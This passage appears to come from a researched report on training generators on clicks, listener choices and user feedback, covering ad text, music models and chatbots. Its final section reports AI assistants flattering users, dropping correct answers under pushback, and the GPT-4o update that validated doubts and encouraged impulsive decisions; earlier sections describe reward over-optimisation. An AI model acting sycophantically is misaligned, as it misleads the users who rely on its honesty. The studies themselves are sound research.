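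The labels are somewhat unreliable. Each text needed at least 2,000 views, but at a click-through rate of 3% that means only about 60 clicks. If two texts have true rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one will get more clicks only about 70% of the time. The delivery system may also have shown the two texts to different people within the same target group. Given these problems, it is unsurprising that the reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs.

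The conversion used for the image scorers turns 57% into a correlation of 0.22 with the recorded click-through rates. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten texts would then raise the click-through rate by about 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for a perfect scorer. A weak reward model can still be useful if training applies it to enough ads.

The objective for reinforcement learning was

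average score − β × KL(model ‖ reference model) − α × length

where length is the number of tokens in the ad. The researchers added the length penalty to the usual objective because the model tended to write ads that were too long. If α were 0.01, for example, an ad with 28 extra tokens would need a score 0.28 higher to break even. A gap of that size is what the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a text that wins 57% of comparisons.

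These penalties did not prevent over-optimisation. After a certain point in training, the reward model's score kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers chose an earlier version of the model by checking it against a second reward model, trained on different data, and by asking people to judge a small number of ads. They therefore used stated preferences to help decide where to stop the training on clicks.

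The experiment ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly assigned 17,217 of them to AdLlama and the rest to the improved imitation model.

| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate (approximate) | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

After adjusting for advertisers' past performance and other characteristics, Jiang and colleagues estimate that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (p = 0.0296). Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. Simply dividing total clicks by total views gives rates of 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%. The number of ad variations rose by 18.5%, while the number of ads stayed about the same.

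### How much of the gain came from training on clicks

Because Meta assigned the models at random, we can be fairly confident that giving advertisers AdLlama caused the increase, although the interval is wide. It is harder to say which difference between the models was responsible.

AdLlama was trained on a large body of real ads and with a reward based on clicks, while the imitation model learned only from curated rewrites. Meta could have trained two more models for comparison. One would imitate the texts with the highest click-through rates, to test whether reinforcement learning was necessary. This model might have matched AdLlama, since imitating highly liked pictures did better than reinforcement learning in the image study. The other would be trained by reinforcement learning on people's stated preferences between the same ads, to test whether clicks were a better target than preference.

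Advertisers also influenced the clicks by deciding which suggestions to run, so the experiment measured the effect of the tool as people used it. AdLlama's users ran more texts, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from. Suppose they went from four texts per ad to five, which is a generous assumption because the actual increase was less than a quarter. If the click-through rates of texts for one ad have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, and the delivery system always found the best one, the extra text alone would raise the click-through rate by a little over 1%. Selection among more texts therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the 6.7%.

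The number of variations rose apparently because advertisers found more of AdLlama's suggestions worth using. They chose texts before they knew how many clicks each would get, so a model trained on viewers' clicks also did better on something close to its users' stated preferences. But advertisers want clicks, so their preferences should be unusually close to the reward. A novelist choosing between sentences might not prefer the suggestions of a model trained this way.

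More clicks do not necessarily mean more sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases or similar outcomes in most cases, and say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. An ad that leaves out the price, for example, could easily attract more clicks but disappoint the people who click.

*Creative4U* (2025) gives a rough idea of how far clicks and purchases can diverge. It describes a model that selects rather than generates images for advertisements, tested on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. In a month-long comparison with an existing method, the model's click-through rate was 2.4% higher and its conversion rate 0.96% higher. If conversion rate means purchases per click, as it usually does in online shopping, each click became slightly more valuable and purchases per view rose by about 3.4%. If it means purchases per view,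 the extra clicks led to purchases less often than usual. Clicks and purchases both rose in either case, but a developer could not have worked out one figure from the other.

### When people engage with what they say they don't want

A click on an ad is at least a step toward something the advertiser wants. Researchers have compared engagement on social media with what users say they want, and the results depend strongly on the type of content.

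Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

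People rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is roughly equivalent to preferring the engagement-ranked tweet in 52% of pairs. But they rated engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, which is equivalent to preferring them in about 45% of pairs. The ranking also selected tweets whose authors seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

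So the correlation between preference and engagement may be weakly positive overall but negative for some topics. Training a generator on engagement might likewise improve most of its output slightly but make its political output worse by its users' own standards. The comparison is imperfect because a feed can only reorder posts that people wrote, whereas a generator could learn to write angrier ones.

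Stated preferences are a flawed training target too, since people may tell a survey what they think they ought to want. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, mainly because it removed attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up could similarly be biased toward telling people that they are right.

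Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a later, longer experiment that William Brady and others published in *Nature*. They randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the prominence of toxic posts and very frequent posters.

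Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% afterwards. After the election, users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed. The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so the lower enjoyment didn't clearly come with more engagement. The feed may not have increased engagement at all, or it may have increased reading time, which those measures would miss. Predicted engagement is distinct from both preference and actual engagement.

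### Generators with engagement in the objective

Some developers now openly train generators on engagement, and in advertising the practice is several years old. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work from 2019 onward that trained text generators on predicted click-through rates, and more recent work that did the same for images. Its own method uses clicks from live ads and is meant to outperform text written by a merchant or the platform. Unlike the historical records used for AdLlama, live feedback can correct the generator when its new texts do worse than the reward model predicted.

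*Recommendation as Generation* (2026) extends this to personalised video. The reward combines real clicks, likes, saves and purchases with engagement predicted by the platform's ranking models, because real reactions are too rare and too slow to train on alone. The objective has the form

maximise user feedback, subject to interest alignment ≥ τ₁ and video quality ≥ τ₂

Interest alignment measures how well a video fits the user's interests, and τ₁ and τ₂ are minimum levels. If two videos both meet these minimums, the one with slightly higher expected feedback scores better on the objective, even if the other looks far better. Adding quality to the reward with a fixed weight could reverse that ranking.

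Training on predicted engagement can also reinforce errors in the predictions. Suppose a ranking model overrates videos with bright captions. Training would make such captions more common, and if the same ranking model also decided which videos to show, videos with those captions would get more views. The resulting clicks could make the captions look more effective than they are, unless the developer compared clicks per view or tested the videos on randomly chosen users.

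A company can also optimise for engagement without retraining the generator. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system in which a generator with fixed weights proposes variations on ads that people wrote. A model trained on past experiments ranks them, and its ranking guides one more round of generation. The ranking model is often not accurate enough to identify the best ad, so it only has to produce a shortlist that contains some good ones. The company then shows the shortlisted ads to real users and moves traffic away from the weak ones as clicks come in.

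## What preference training has done to generated music

Suno generates two versions of a song for every request, and the user's next actions can show which one they preferred. Music Business Worldwide reports that the company uses "signals" of this preference to learn which elements of a song people are more likely to enjoy. Such data helped train v6, the model family that replaced all of Suno's earlier models on 9 September 2026. The clearest measurements of how this kind of training affects music come from researchers working with other models.

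### What Suno has said about v6

Music Business Worldwide asked Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, how v6 could improve on earlier models without recordings from Universal and Sony. He credited the models' design, technical breakthroughs and the way Suno tunes them on preferences, and said that "a lot of the things that make these models better" are not the training data.

If the tuning caused most of the improvement, Suno would be strong evidence for the training explanation. But a better design could improve the songs without preference data, and Brody didn't say how much each cause contributed. He also had a reason to play down the role of the recordings, since Universal and Sony are suing Suno over them. Suno changed its recordings and its tuning at the same time, so even a careful comparison of v6 with the previous model couldn't separate their effects. Only Suno could do that,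 by comparing v6 before and after preference training.

Suno says the user data in v6 consists of preferences, not uploaded audio, though its terms of service let it improve its models with anything users submit or generate. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, v6 also incorporates what Suno learned about preferences from its earlier models. Users formed those preferences while listening to songs from models trained on the old recordings. If Suno reused the users' actual choices, those recordings may still have influenced v6 indirectly.

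Suno hasn't disclosed what the signals are or how much weight each gets. They could include thumbs-up votes, publishing, downloads, listening time, skips and replays. If someone plays the first version to the end and leaves the second after ten seconds, a developer could record this as a preference for the first, and in the training data it would look the same as an explicit vote. Listening time would then be part of the reward, even though the company could truthfully say that it trains on preferences.

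Suno also collects explicit ratings. Its *What's New* page describes "Listen & Rank", a feature that gives users free credits for rating other creators' clips, and says that every rating helps to improve the models. These raters didn't write the prompts, so their judgments may resemble an audience's more than a creator's. They may also rate clips quickly to earn credits, which would favour songs that make a good first impression.

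Some of Suno's personalisation doesn't seem to involve retraining. Its "My Taste" feature learns a user's usual genres and moods and applies them when the user presses the Magic Wand button. If this only adds words to the request, any extra appeal comes from how Suno deploys the model rather than from further training.

### The less predictable model

Suno describes v6 as reliable and consistently polished, and sells a second model, v6-wild, as "less predictable and more varied". Brody says in Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* that musicians and producers often want something closer to a brainstorming partner, rather than the single best output.

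This would make sense if preference training had narrowed the main model's output and Suno had trained v6-wild less strongly on preferences. But Suno could also have raised the sampling temperature or used a different reward, and it already offered sliders for how weird a song should be. Brody declined to tell Engadget how the models work, so v6-wild is only weak evidence that preference training reduces variety in music.

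A company might sell both because the better choice depends on how many songs a user makes. Suppose v6's songs have an average appeal of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while v6-wild's have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. Someone who makes one song would do better on average with v6. Someone who makes four and keeps the best will do about equally well with either, and someone who makes ten can expect the best to have an appeal of about 1.5 with v6 and 2.1 with v6-wild.

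### MusicRL and its 300,000 choices

The founding experiment in this field was MusicRL, which Cideron and colleagues at Google DeepMind built in 2023 and 2024 from MusicLM, a model that generates music by next-token prediction. They put MusicLM on a public website, where each prompt produced two 20-second clips and the user could award a trophy to one of them. Users got no instructions about what to listen for. The researchers kept only the choices of users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

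The researchers trained a reward model on 285,000 of these pairs, and it predicted the user's choice in 60% of the remaining 15,000. This is modestly better than chance, but members of the team also agreed with the users only 60% of the time when they judged 156 pairs themselves. A reward model trained from scratch did no better than chance, so the researchers started theirs from MusicLM's weights, which means that predicting listeners' choices depended on what MusicLM had learned from recordings.

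One version of MusicRL was trained by reinforcement learning on a reward based on users' choices. A second used two automatic rewards, one for how well a clip matched its prompt and one for its sound quality. A third used the automatic rewards first and then the users' choices. Selected raters compared the models on 101 prompts, with three raters for each comparison.

| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first model |
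|---|---|
| Users' choices against the base model | 74% |
| Automatic rewards against the base model | 83% |
| Both against the base model | 87% |
| Both against automatic rewards alone | 66% |
| Both against users' choices alone | 62% |

This is good evidence for the training explanation. The reinforcement learning used written captions and no recordings, so the tuned models had no more human music to imitate than the base model did. But about 4 million of the captions came from descriptions of 150,000 popular songs, so the models were trained mainly on requests for that kind of music. Training a control model on the same captions with a meaningless reward would show whether this skew in the captions affected the results.

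The win rate of 74% also shows that a weak reward model can have a large effect. Training raised the average score from the user-choice reward model from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 should produce a win rate of 95%, while 74% corresponds to a gap of about 1.0. If the version that raters heard had the full gain, their judgments did not reflect about two thirds of it. Some of this shortfall is probably due to over-optimisation, which set in after fewer than 2,000 training steps. Some may be due to a difference in taste, because the raters were experienced listeners, while ordinary users of the website awarded the trophies.

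### What the trophies say about appeal

Cideron and colleagues also examined what influenced users' choices. Users gave the trophy to the clip that better matched its prompt, according to an automatic score, in 51.6% of pairs, and to the clip with the higher predicted sound quality in 53.3%. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input made little difference to its accuracy. The researchers conclude that users' choices also depended on something else, which they call musicality.

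Something other than quality probably did affect users' choices, but these figures don't show that quality mattered little. Both clips in each pair came from the same model and prompt, so many pairs may have had no noticeable difference in quality. The automatic quality score is also an imperfect measure of what people hear. Training on users' choices raised that score from 3.5 to 4 on a five-point scale, even though it wasn't part of the reward, which suggests that the choices did favour better sound. The score for matching the prompt fell slightly during the same training, from 0.58 to 0.55.

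In another test, the reward model was given only three to five seconds of each clip, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. It still kept more than half of its lead over chance. A listener can hear sound quality and choice of instruments in that time, but not a melody that develops over 20 seconds. The four-point drop suggests that users also cared about how the music continued.

None of this measures attention. The data doesn't include replays, and a user who awards a trophy has compared two short clips once and may never want to hear the winner again.

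The rule that users had to listen to both clips makes attention even harder to study. Suppose 100 users receive a clip with a slow opening, and 40 stop listening before the end. If the rule required users to finish both clips, the data would exclude the 40 whose attention the clip lost. Cideron and colleagues don't say how much of a clip a user had to hear. The rule was sensible for a study of preference, because a choice between a clip the user heard and one they didn't is weak evidence about either.

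### A reward model for many generators

MusicRL's reward model learned from choices between the outputs of one system. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer on about 17,500 comparisons between clips from many generators. The comparisons came from four public collections. One, Music Arena, contains website visitors' votes between two systems' responses to the same request. Another contains the crowdworkers' choices that Huang and colleagues collected.

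TuneJury picked the preferred clip in 71% of 2,035 held-out comparisons. Its accuracy was 67% on the biggest collection and 91% on SongEval, where the researchers had built the pairs from songs with clearly different ratings. It was right in about 97% of pairs with the largest score gaps and did no better than chance in those with the smallest.

TuneJury did worse on newer generators. On Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after its training data ended, it agreed with listeners only about 54% of the time, and about 64% in April. Correcting for each system's average score, using about 100 new votes, raised agreement by about five percentage points in February and March but didn't help in April. A developer who relies on a fixed scorer may therefore be training a new model on preferences learned from older models' music. Suno can avoid this more easily, since it can collect new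 user choices whenever it releases a model.

TuneJury's scores also depend heavily on the kind of music. In one large collection of human recordings, happy, folk and jazz tracks scored highest and industrial and experimental tracks lowest, about 2 points apart. In another, clips of guitar, piano or violin scored about 0.8 higher than clips of voice, drums or synthesiser. So a model could raise its score by changing the instruments rather than improving the playing, at least when the prompt leaves the choice of instruments open.

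### Training a generator on its best-scoring clips

Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to train FluxAudio-S, a small open music generator. They generated nine clips for each of 100 prompts, kept the 90 highest-scoring clips, and trained the generator to imitate them. They repeated this at three learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model. At the lowest rate they also ran two further rounds, each starting from the previous round's model.

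The distance in this table is the MAUVE-type measure that Huang and colleagues developed. Higher values mean the clips are less like a reference set of 706 human-made tracks.

| Version | Average reward | Distance from human tracks | Prompts with a higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | −0.26 | 1.76 | |
| Low learning rate | −0.10 | 2.05 | 67 of 100 |
| Middle learning rate | 0.11 | 2.04 | 73 of 100 |
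| High learning rate | 0.15 | 2.43 | 75 of 100 |
| Low rate, second round | −0.22 | 2.59 | 48 of 100 |
| Low rate, third round | −0.43 | 2.74 | 41 of 100 |

A single round raised the reward by between 0.17 and 0.42. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a typical clip from the trained model should beat one from the original in 54% to 60% of comparisons. The 90 selected clips that the models learned to imitate had an average reward of 0.73, about one point above the original generator's average, so training closed between a sixth and two fifths of that gap. The researchers tested the models on the same 100 prompts used in training, and the gain on new prompts could be smaller. They also collected no new human judgments, so the higher TuneJury scores don't establish that people preferred the trained models.

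In the later rounds the reward itself fell, until the model scored worse than before any training, unlike in over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising as quality falls. Kim and colleagues blame a loss of variety, because each round selects from a generator that the previous round has already narrowed. The small number of examples probably made this worse. Each round ran for 5,000 steps with 16 clips per step, so it used each of its 90 examples about 890 times. More examples, or a penalty for moving away from the original model, might have prevented the decline.

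TuneJury's agreement with listeners on unseen pairs is much better evidence that it measures a real preference than the combination of higher reward and greater distance from human music. The researchers argue that this combination is independent evidence, but that isn't convincing. If a scorer simply rewarded loudness, scores would also rise and the music would also drift from the reference tracks as it got louder.

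### Closer to human music or further from it

The 706 reference tracks come from a curated part of an open music library and are not FluxAudio-S's training data. The training explanation predicts that preference training moves a model away from the music it learned from, but the table does not establish this. A model could move away from the reference tracks while moving closer to other human music.

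The reference tracks have an average TuneJury score of 1.18, far above any version of FluxAudio-S, so in principle the generator could have raised its score by becoming more like them. Another of the experiments shows that this can happen. Kim and colleagues took TangoFlux, a generator of music and other sounds, and left its weights unchanged. They adjusted only the random noise from which it starts each clip, so that the finished clip would score higher.

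After this search, TangoFlux's average reward had risen from −0.98 to 0.58, with improvements on all 100 prompts, and its distance from the human tracks had fallen from 4.26 to 2.05. The same method raised the reward of a small version of Stable Audio Open from 0.16 to 0.40, but that model's distance from the human tracks also rose, from 1.07 to 1.57.

The obvious explanation is that TangoFlux started far from the reference tracks and could improve by making its music more ordinary, while the other model was already close. The other model's result is fragile because it rests on 30 prompts, and the researchers warn that a different version of the software could move the distance in the opposite direction. The TangoFlux result is larger and more reliable, and it shows that optimising for predicted preference can make output more like human music.

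Different measures of distance can even disagree about the same clips. In best-of-n tests with up to 32 clips per prompt and TuneJury as the scorer, the researchers measured the kept clips with two versions of Fréchet audio distance, which used different encoders (CLAP and MERT), and with the MAUVE-type measure. These are the results for a medium-sized MusicGen:

| Clips per prompt | Reward | Fréchet distance (CLAP) | Fréchet distance (MERT) | MAUVE-type distance |
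|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 4.27 | 1.97 |
| 32 | 1.33 | 0.37 | 4.60 | 1.22 |

With 32 clips per prompt, the kept clips are closer to human music than ordinary clips on two of the measures and further away on the third. The last column also rises by about 0.6 and then falls by more than that. In the training experiment, a single round at the low or middle rate moved the same measure by only about 0.3, so that change could well be noise, but the rise of nearly 1.0 after three rounds is harder to explain as noise.

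The scorer may also be part of the problem. Listeners rated real music highest for musicality in one set of clips, but TuneJury ranked it third, below two versions of MusicGen. Real recordings appear in only one of TuneJury's four training collections, where they won 59% of their comparisons, a lower share than two early versions of Suno. Kim and colleagues note that those recordings are mostly amateur work. Where generated and human music differ, a generator trained on this scorer would get little reward for sounding more like a human recording, so the training could move it away from human music even if listeners would prefer the opposite.

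### Rewards without listeners

Collecting people's choices is expensive, so many developers of music models use other programs to choose instead. *DiffRhythm+* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator of full-length songs on pairs selected by automatic scorers. In each group of generated songs, the highest-scoring song was the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser, if the gap between their scores was large enough. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined three automatic scores. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used audio-language models, which can answer questions about an audio clip, to grade songs on seven qualities.

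| System | What supplied the reward | How people's judgment entered |
|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm+ | SongEval for songs, Audiobox-Aesthetics for instrumentals | Both scorers learned from human ratings |
| MR-FlowDPO | Match to the prompt, production quality, musical consistency | The quality scorer learned from human ratings |
| Rubric-based training | Grades from an audio-language model | The researchers wrote the criteria and chose their weights |

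SongEval predicts how professional musicians would rate a song for qualities such as memorability and coherence. Audiobox-Aesthetics predicts ratings of qualities such as enjoyment and production. These rewards are therefore based on human judgments, but the judgments are mostly of other music, by people who never heard the output of the model being trained.

DiffRhythm+ shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of training data from those of preference training. Its developers first trained the model on about 120,000 hours of recordings. They then used the same two scorers both to pick the best 25,000 hours for further training and to choose between the model's own songs. If the finished model writes memorable songs, the scorers may have contributed through either step. And if the scorers favour pop, as Modrzejewski and colleagues report of scorers trained on SongEval's ratings, both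 steps would push the model towards pop.

Generated songs also scored suspiciously well on Audiobox, where one version of DiffRhythm+ received 7.35 for enjoyment and real songs received 7.16. On SongEval, the same version scored 3.29 for overall musicality, below the 3.82 for real songs. The Audiobox scores alone could therefore suggest that the model had surpassed human musicians.

### When the scores and the listeners disagree

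MR-FlowDPO shows that greater distance from human music is not a reliable sign that generated music has become worse. Training raised a smaller model's Fréchet audio distance, a measure of how far its output is from human music, from 2.70 to 6.47, and a larger model's from 4.96 to 11.26. Yet Ziv and colleagues report that listeners consistently preferred the trained models' music for its sound quality, musicality and match to the prompt.

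The reference set, a collection of 10-second clips called MusicCaps, explains some of this. The researchers removed captions that mention poor audio before their listening test, but apparently left the corresponding clips in the set used to calculate the distance. A model that learned to avoid poor sound would move away from those clips, and listeners would be right to prefer it. The trained models also kept a steadier tempo than the originals, which could be an improvement or a loss of variety, depending on the music.

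Some of the change may have come from the prompts rather than the preference training. The researchers added a line to each prompt stating how high the scores should be, much as a user might ask for "high quality". A version of the smaller model that used these prompts without preference training had a distance of 8.73, even further from the reference clips than the trained model. It also scored slightly higher on production quality, at 8.25 compared with 8.10. The trained model did better on predicted enjoyment and steadiness of tempo, so preference training apparently added something, but comparing the trained model only with the original would overstate the training's effect.

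Ziv and colleagues used a consistency score to reward music that made sense from one moment to the next, but silence and noise also scored highly. They noticed this and set an upper limit on the score when they selected training pairs. Without that limit, training could have taught the model to produce silence.

Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of training a generator on only one score. They ranked pairs with a single scorer, trained a small MusicGen on them, and measured the change in all three scores. The last row shows the results of training on grades from Qwen2-Audio, one of their audio-language models.

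| Pairs ranked by | Match to prompt | SongEval | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to prompt | +0.013 | +0.05 | −0.19 |
| SongEval | +0.005 | +0.20 | −0.35 |
| Audiobox | −0.019 | −0.05 | +0.58 |
| Qwen2-Audio's grades | +0.005 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

Training on any single score improved that score but lowered at least one other. Training on grades for seven qualities avoided this trade-off, but the gains were tiny. The researchers attribute the balance to the breadth of the criteria, although it may also be because the model hardly changed. On ACE-Step, a larger generator, another training method produced bigger gains from the same kind of grades, but some of the trade-offs returned. Training on Qwen2-Audio's grades raised the SongEval and Audiobox scores the most but reduced the match to the prompt by a quarter to a third.

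Another grader, Music Flamingo, gave all seven qualities the same grade on more than 98% of clips when it graded them together. After training on these grades, the generator did worse on all three outside scores, even though Music Flamingo's own grades rose for all seven qualities.

Wang and colleagues then asked seven people to compare their best model with the original. The listeners preferred the trained model in 36 of 52 judgments (69%), and the researchers conclude that the improvement is audible. Their confidence interval, which allows for differences between listeners and captions, runs from 48% to 89%, so it includes 50%, which would mean no preference. A simple test supports their conclusion (p = 0.008), but it treats the judgments as independent even though the same people made many of them.

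### From preference to listening

The rewards in these five papers are based on what people chose, or on what a program predicts people would rate highly. None of them includes skips, completed plays or replays.

Kim and colleagues compared TuneJury's predicted preference scores for 106,401 human-made tracks from the Free Music Archive, an online music library, with the number of times people had played each track. The rank correlation was 0.285. If both quantities followed bell curves, TuneJury would give the more-played track the higher score in about 60% of random pairs. The most-played tenth of tracks scored 1.5 points higher on average than the least-played tenth. For a gap of that size, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that listeners would choose the more-played track 82% of the time.

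This is a much stronger relationship than Khurana and colleagues found between preference scores and likes on company pictures. But genre may explain much of it, because TuneJury gives experimental music low scores and such music presumably has fewer listeners. The archive's tracks also range from professional recordings to very rough ones, which makes them easier to tell apart. A generator's responses to the same prompt differ much less, and the correlation among them could be close to zero. Play counts also depend on how long a track has been available, and they don't show whether people finished it.

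These scorers are poor substitutes for a measure of attention, partly because their training data can leave out outright rejections. Music Arena lets people vote that both clips are bad, and they did so in 25% of the comparisons from April 2026. Kim and colleagues left such votes out when they trained TuneJury, because the votes don't show which clip is better. TuneJury therefore learned which of two clips people liked more, but not when they would have turned both off.

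TuneJury also gives a whole track a single score, based partly on an average over its length. When the researchers scored eight tracks in 10-second windows, each track's worst window scored −1.53 on average, compared with 0.03 for the full tracks. Someone choosing between two finished songs may forgive a dull passage, but a listener who can skip may leave before the song improves.

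## What happens when chatbots are trained on user feedback

Chatbot users react to nearly every reply by pressing thumbs-up, asking for another version, arguing, continuing the conversation or leaving. A developer can turn any of these reactions into a reward. Chatbot researchers have also measured whether people stayed longer and came back, which the music experiments did not. The side effect they have studied most is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its users or flatters them at the expense of the truth.

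### Why agreement earns rewards

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five praised a piece of writing more if the user claimed to like it and less if they claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Hinting at a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

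The developers of all five had used human feedback. But all five models had also learned from human writing, in which people flatter and defer to each other, so this common behaviour doesn't identify its cause. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply, and had GPT-4 label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which the features supply the score:

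P(A beats B) = sigmoid(Σ weight × difference)

When crowdworkers chose between two replies, matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted their choices. They also favoured truthful replies.

No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But even a preference this weak can greatly change a model's output when β is low, as with catchy songs.

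Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They used it to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. A reply that convincingly agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher in 45% of cases. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained corrections, though less reliably for hard misconceptions. They were judging somebody else's mistake, and people who held the belief themselves might have been harder to persuade.

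Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model gave replies that deferred less to suggested answers and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model came to repeat more of the user's mistakes, and its praise depended more on what the user liked. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its original behaviour than picking the best of 32 replies, which gives a divergence of at most 2.5 nats. The starting models and prompts also differed. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when the reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been the only source of its sycophancy.

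### What base models already do

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model to the released assistant, to find where sycophancy arises in training. The stages in between are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and usually DPO. The models come from five families and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions and used only those that a model answered correctly when nobody tried to influence it.

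In one test, a wrong claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. The researchers measured how far ahead the model's own answer was:

lead = ln(P(own answer) / P(suggested answer))

A user's claim can change a model's answer to the suggested one only if it removes the whole lead of the model's own answer. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. The lead, measured as the natural log of their ratio, is 1.1, so a claim that reduces it by 1.5 changes the answer. If later training raises the lead to 5, a claim that reduces it by 3 does not change the answer. Counting changed answers would therefore make the later model look less sycophantic, even though the claim influenced it twice as much.

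Every base model deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind in each family and dataset, and the difference had the same direction in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect isn't deference, because merely mentioning an option had between half and all the effect of a professor's endorsement. Still, this kind of sycophancy fits the training-data explanation well. Later training made the lead of a model's preferred answer between two and twenty times larger, so the released models changed their answers less often.

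The results were very different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept those they held most firmly. The released models changed more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the models with later training adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases. One base model, Llama 3.1, also adopted the wrong alternative about half the time, so imitation of ordinary text can produce some of this behaviour.

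Preference training didn't always cause the rest of this behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO, a preference-training method, then made it give in less. In the OLMo 2 family, the behaviour increased at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary training by prediction, so a model might learn to give in by imitating examples of assistants that apologise when challenged. Yao and colleagues don't identify which part of the training caused the behaviour.

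The comparison with base models is also slightly unfair because those models had not been trained to hold a conversation. A base model that repeats its answer may not be treating the objection as a request to reconsider, and the researchers had to exclude one model because it stopped answering with a letter. They also cite work in which small base models abandoned about half of their answers under a similar challenge, and a study in which the behaviour increased mainly during preference training.

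Sycophancy may need to be divided further. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. If the modes are distinct, training could strengthen one while weakening another, and an overall score would not show these separate changes.

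None of these tests measures engagement. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that researchers haven't evaluated how people perceive the replies labelled sycophantic. A user may enjoy hearing that their poem is excellent, but could easily find a chatbot useless if it drops a correct answer at the first objection. To find out whether sycophancy attracts people, researchers need reactions from actual users.

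### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this kind of user feedback when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous model the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations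 sometimes made the effects worse, the company found.

A small change in weighting can have this result even if neither signal changes. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 1 higher on predicted thumbs-up:

reward gap = −0.5 × main weight + 1 × thumbs weight

Training discourages flattery when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a gap of −0.2, and encourages it when they are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a gap of +0.1. At β = 0.1, the odds of a flattering reply at the optimum would be about 20 times higher with the second pair of weights.

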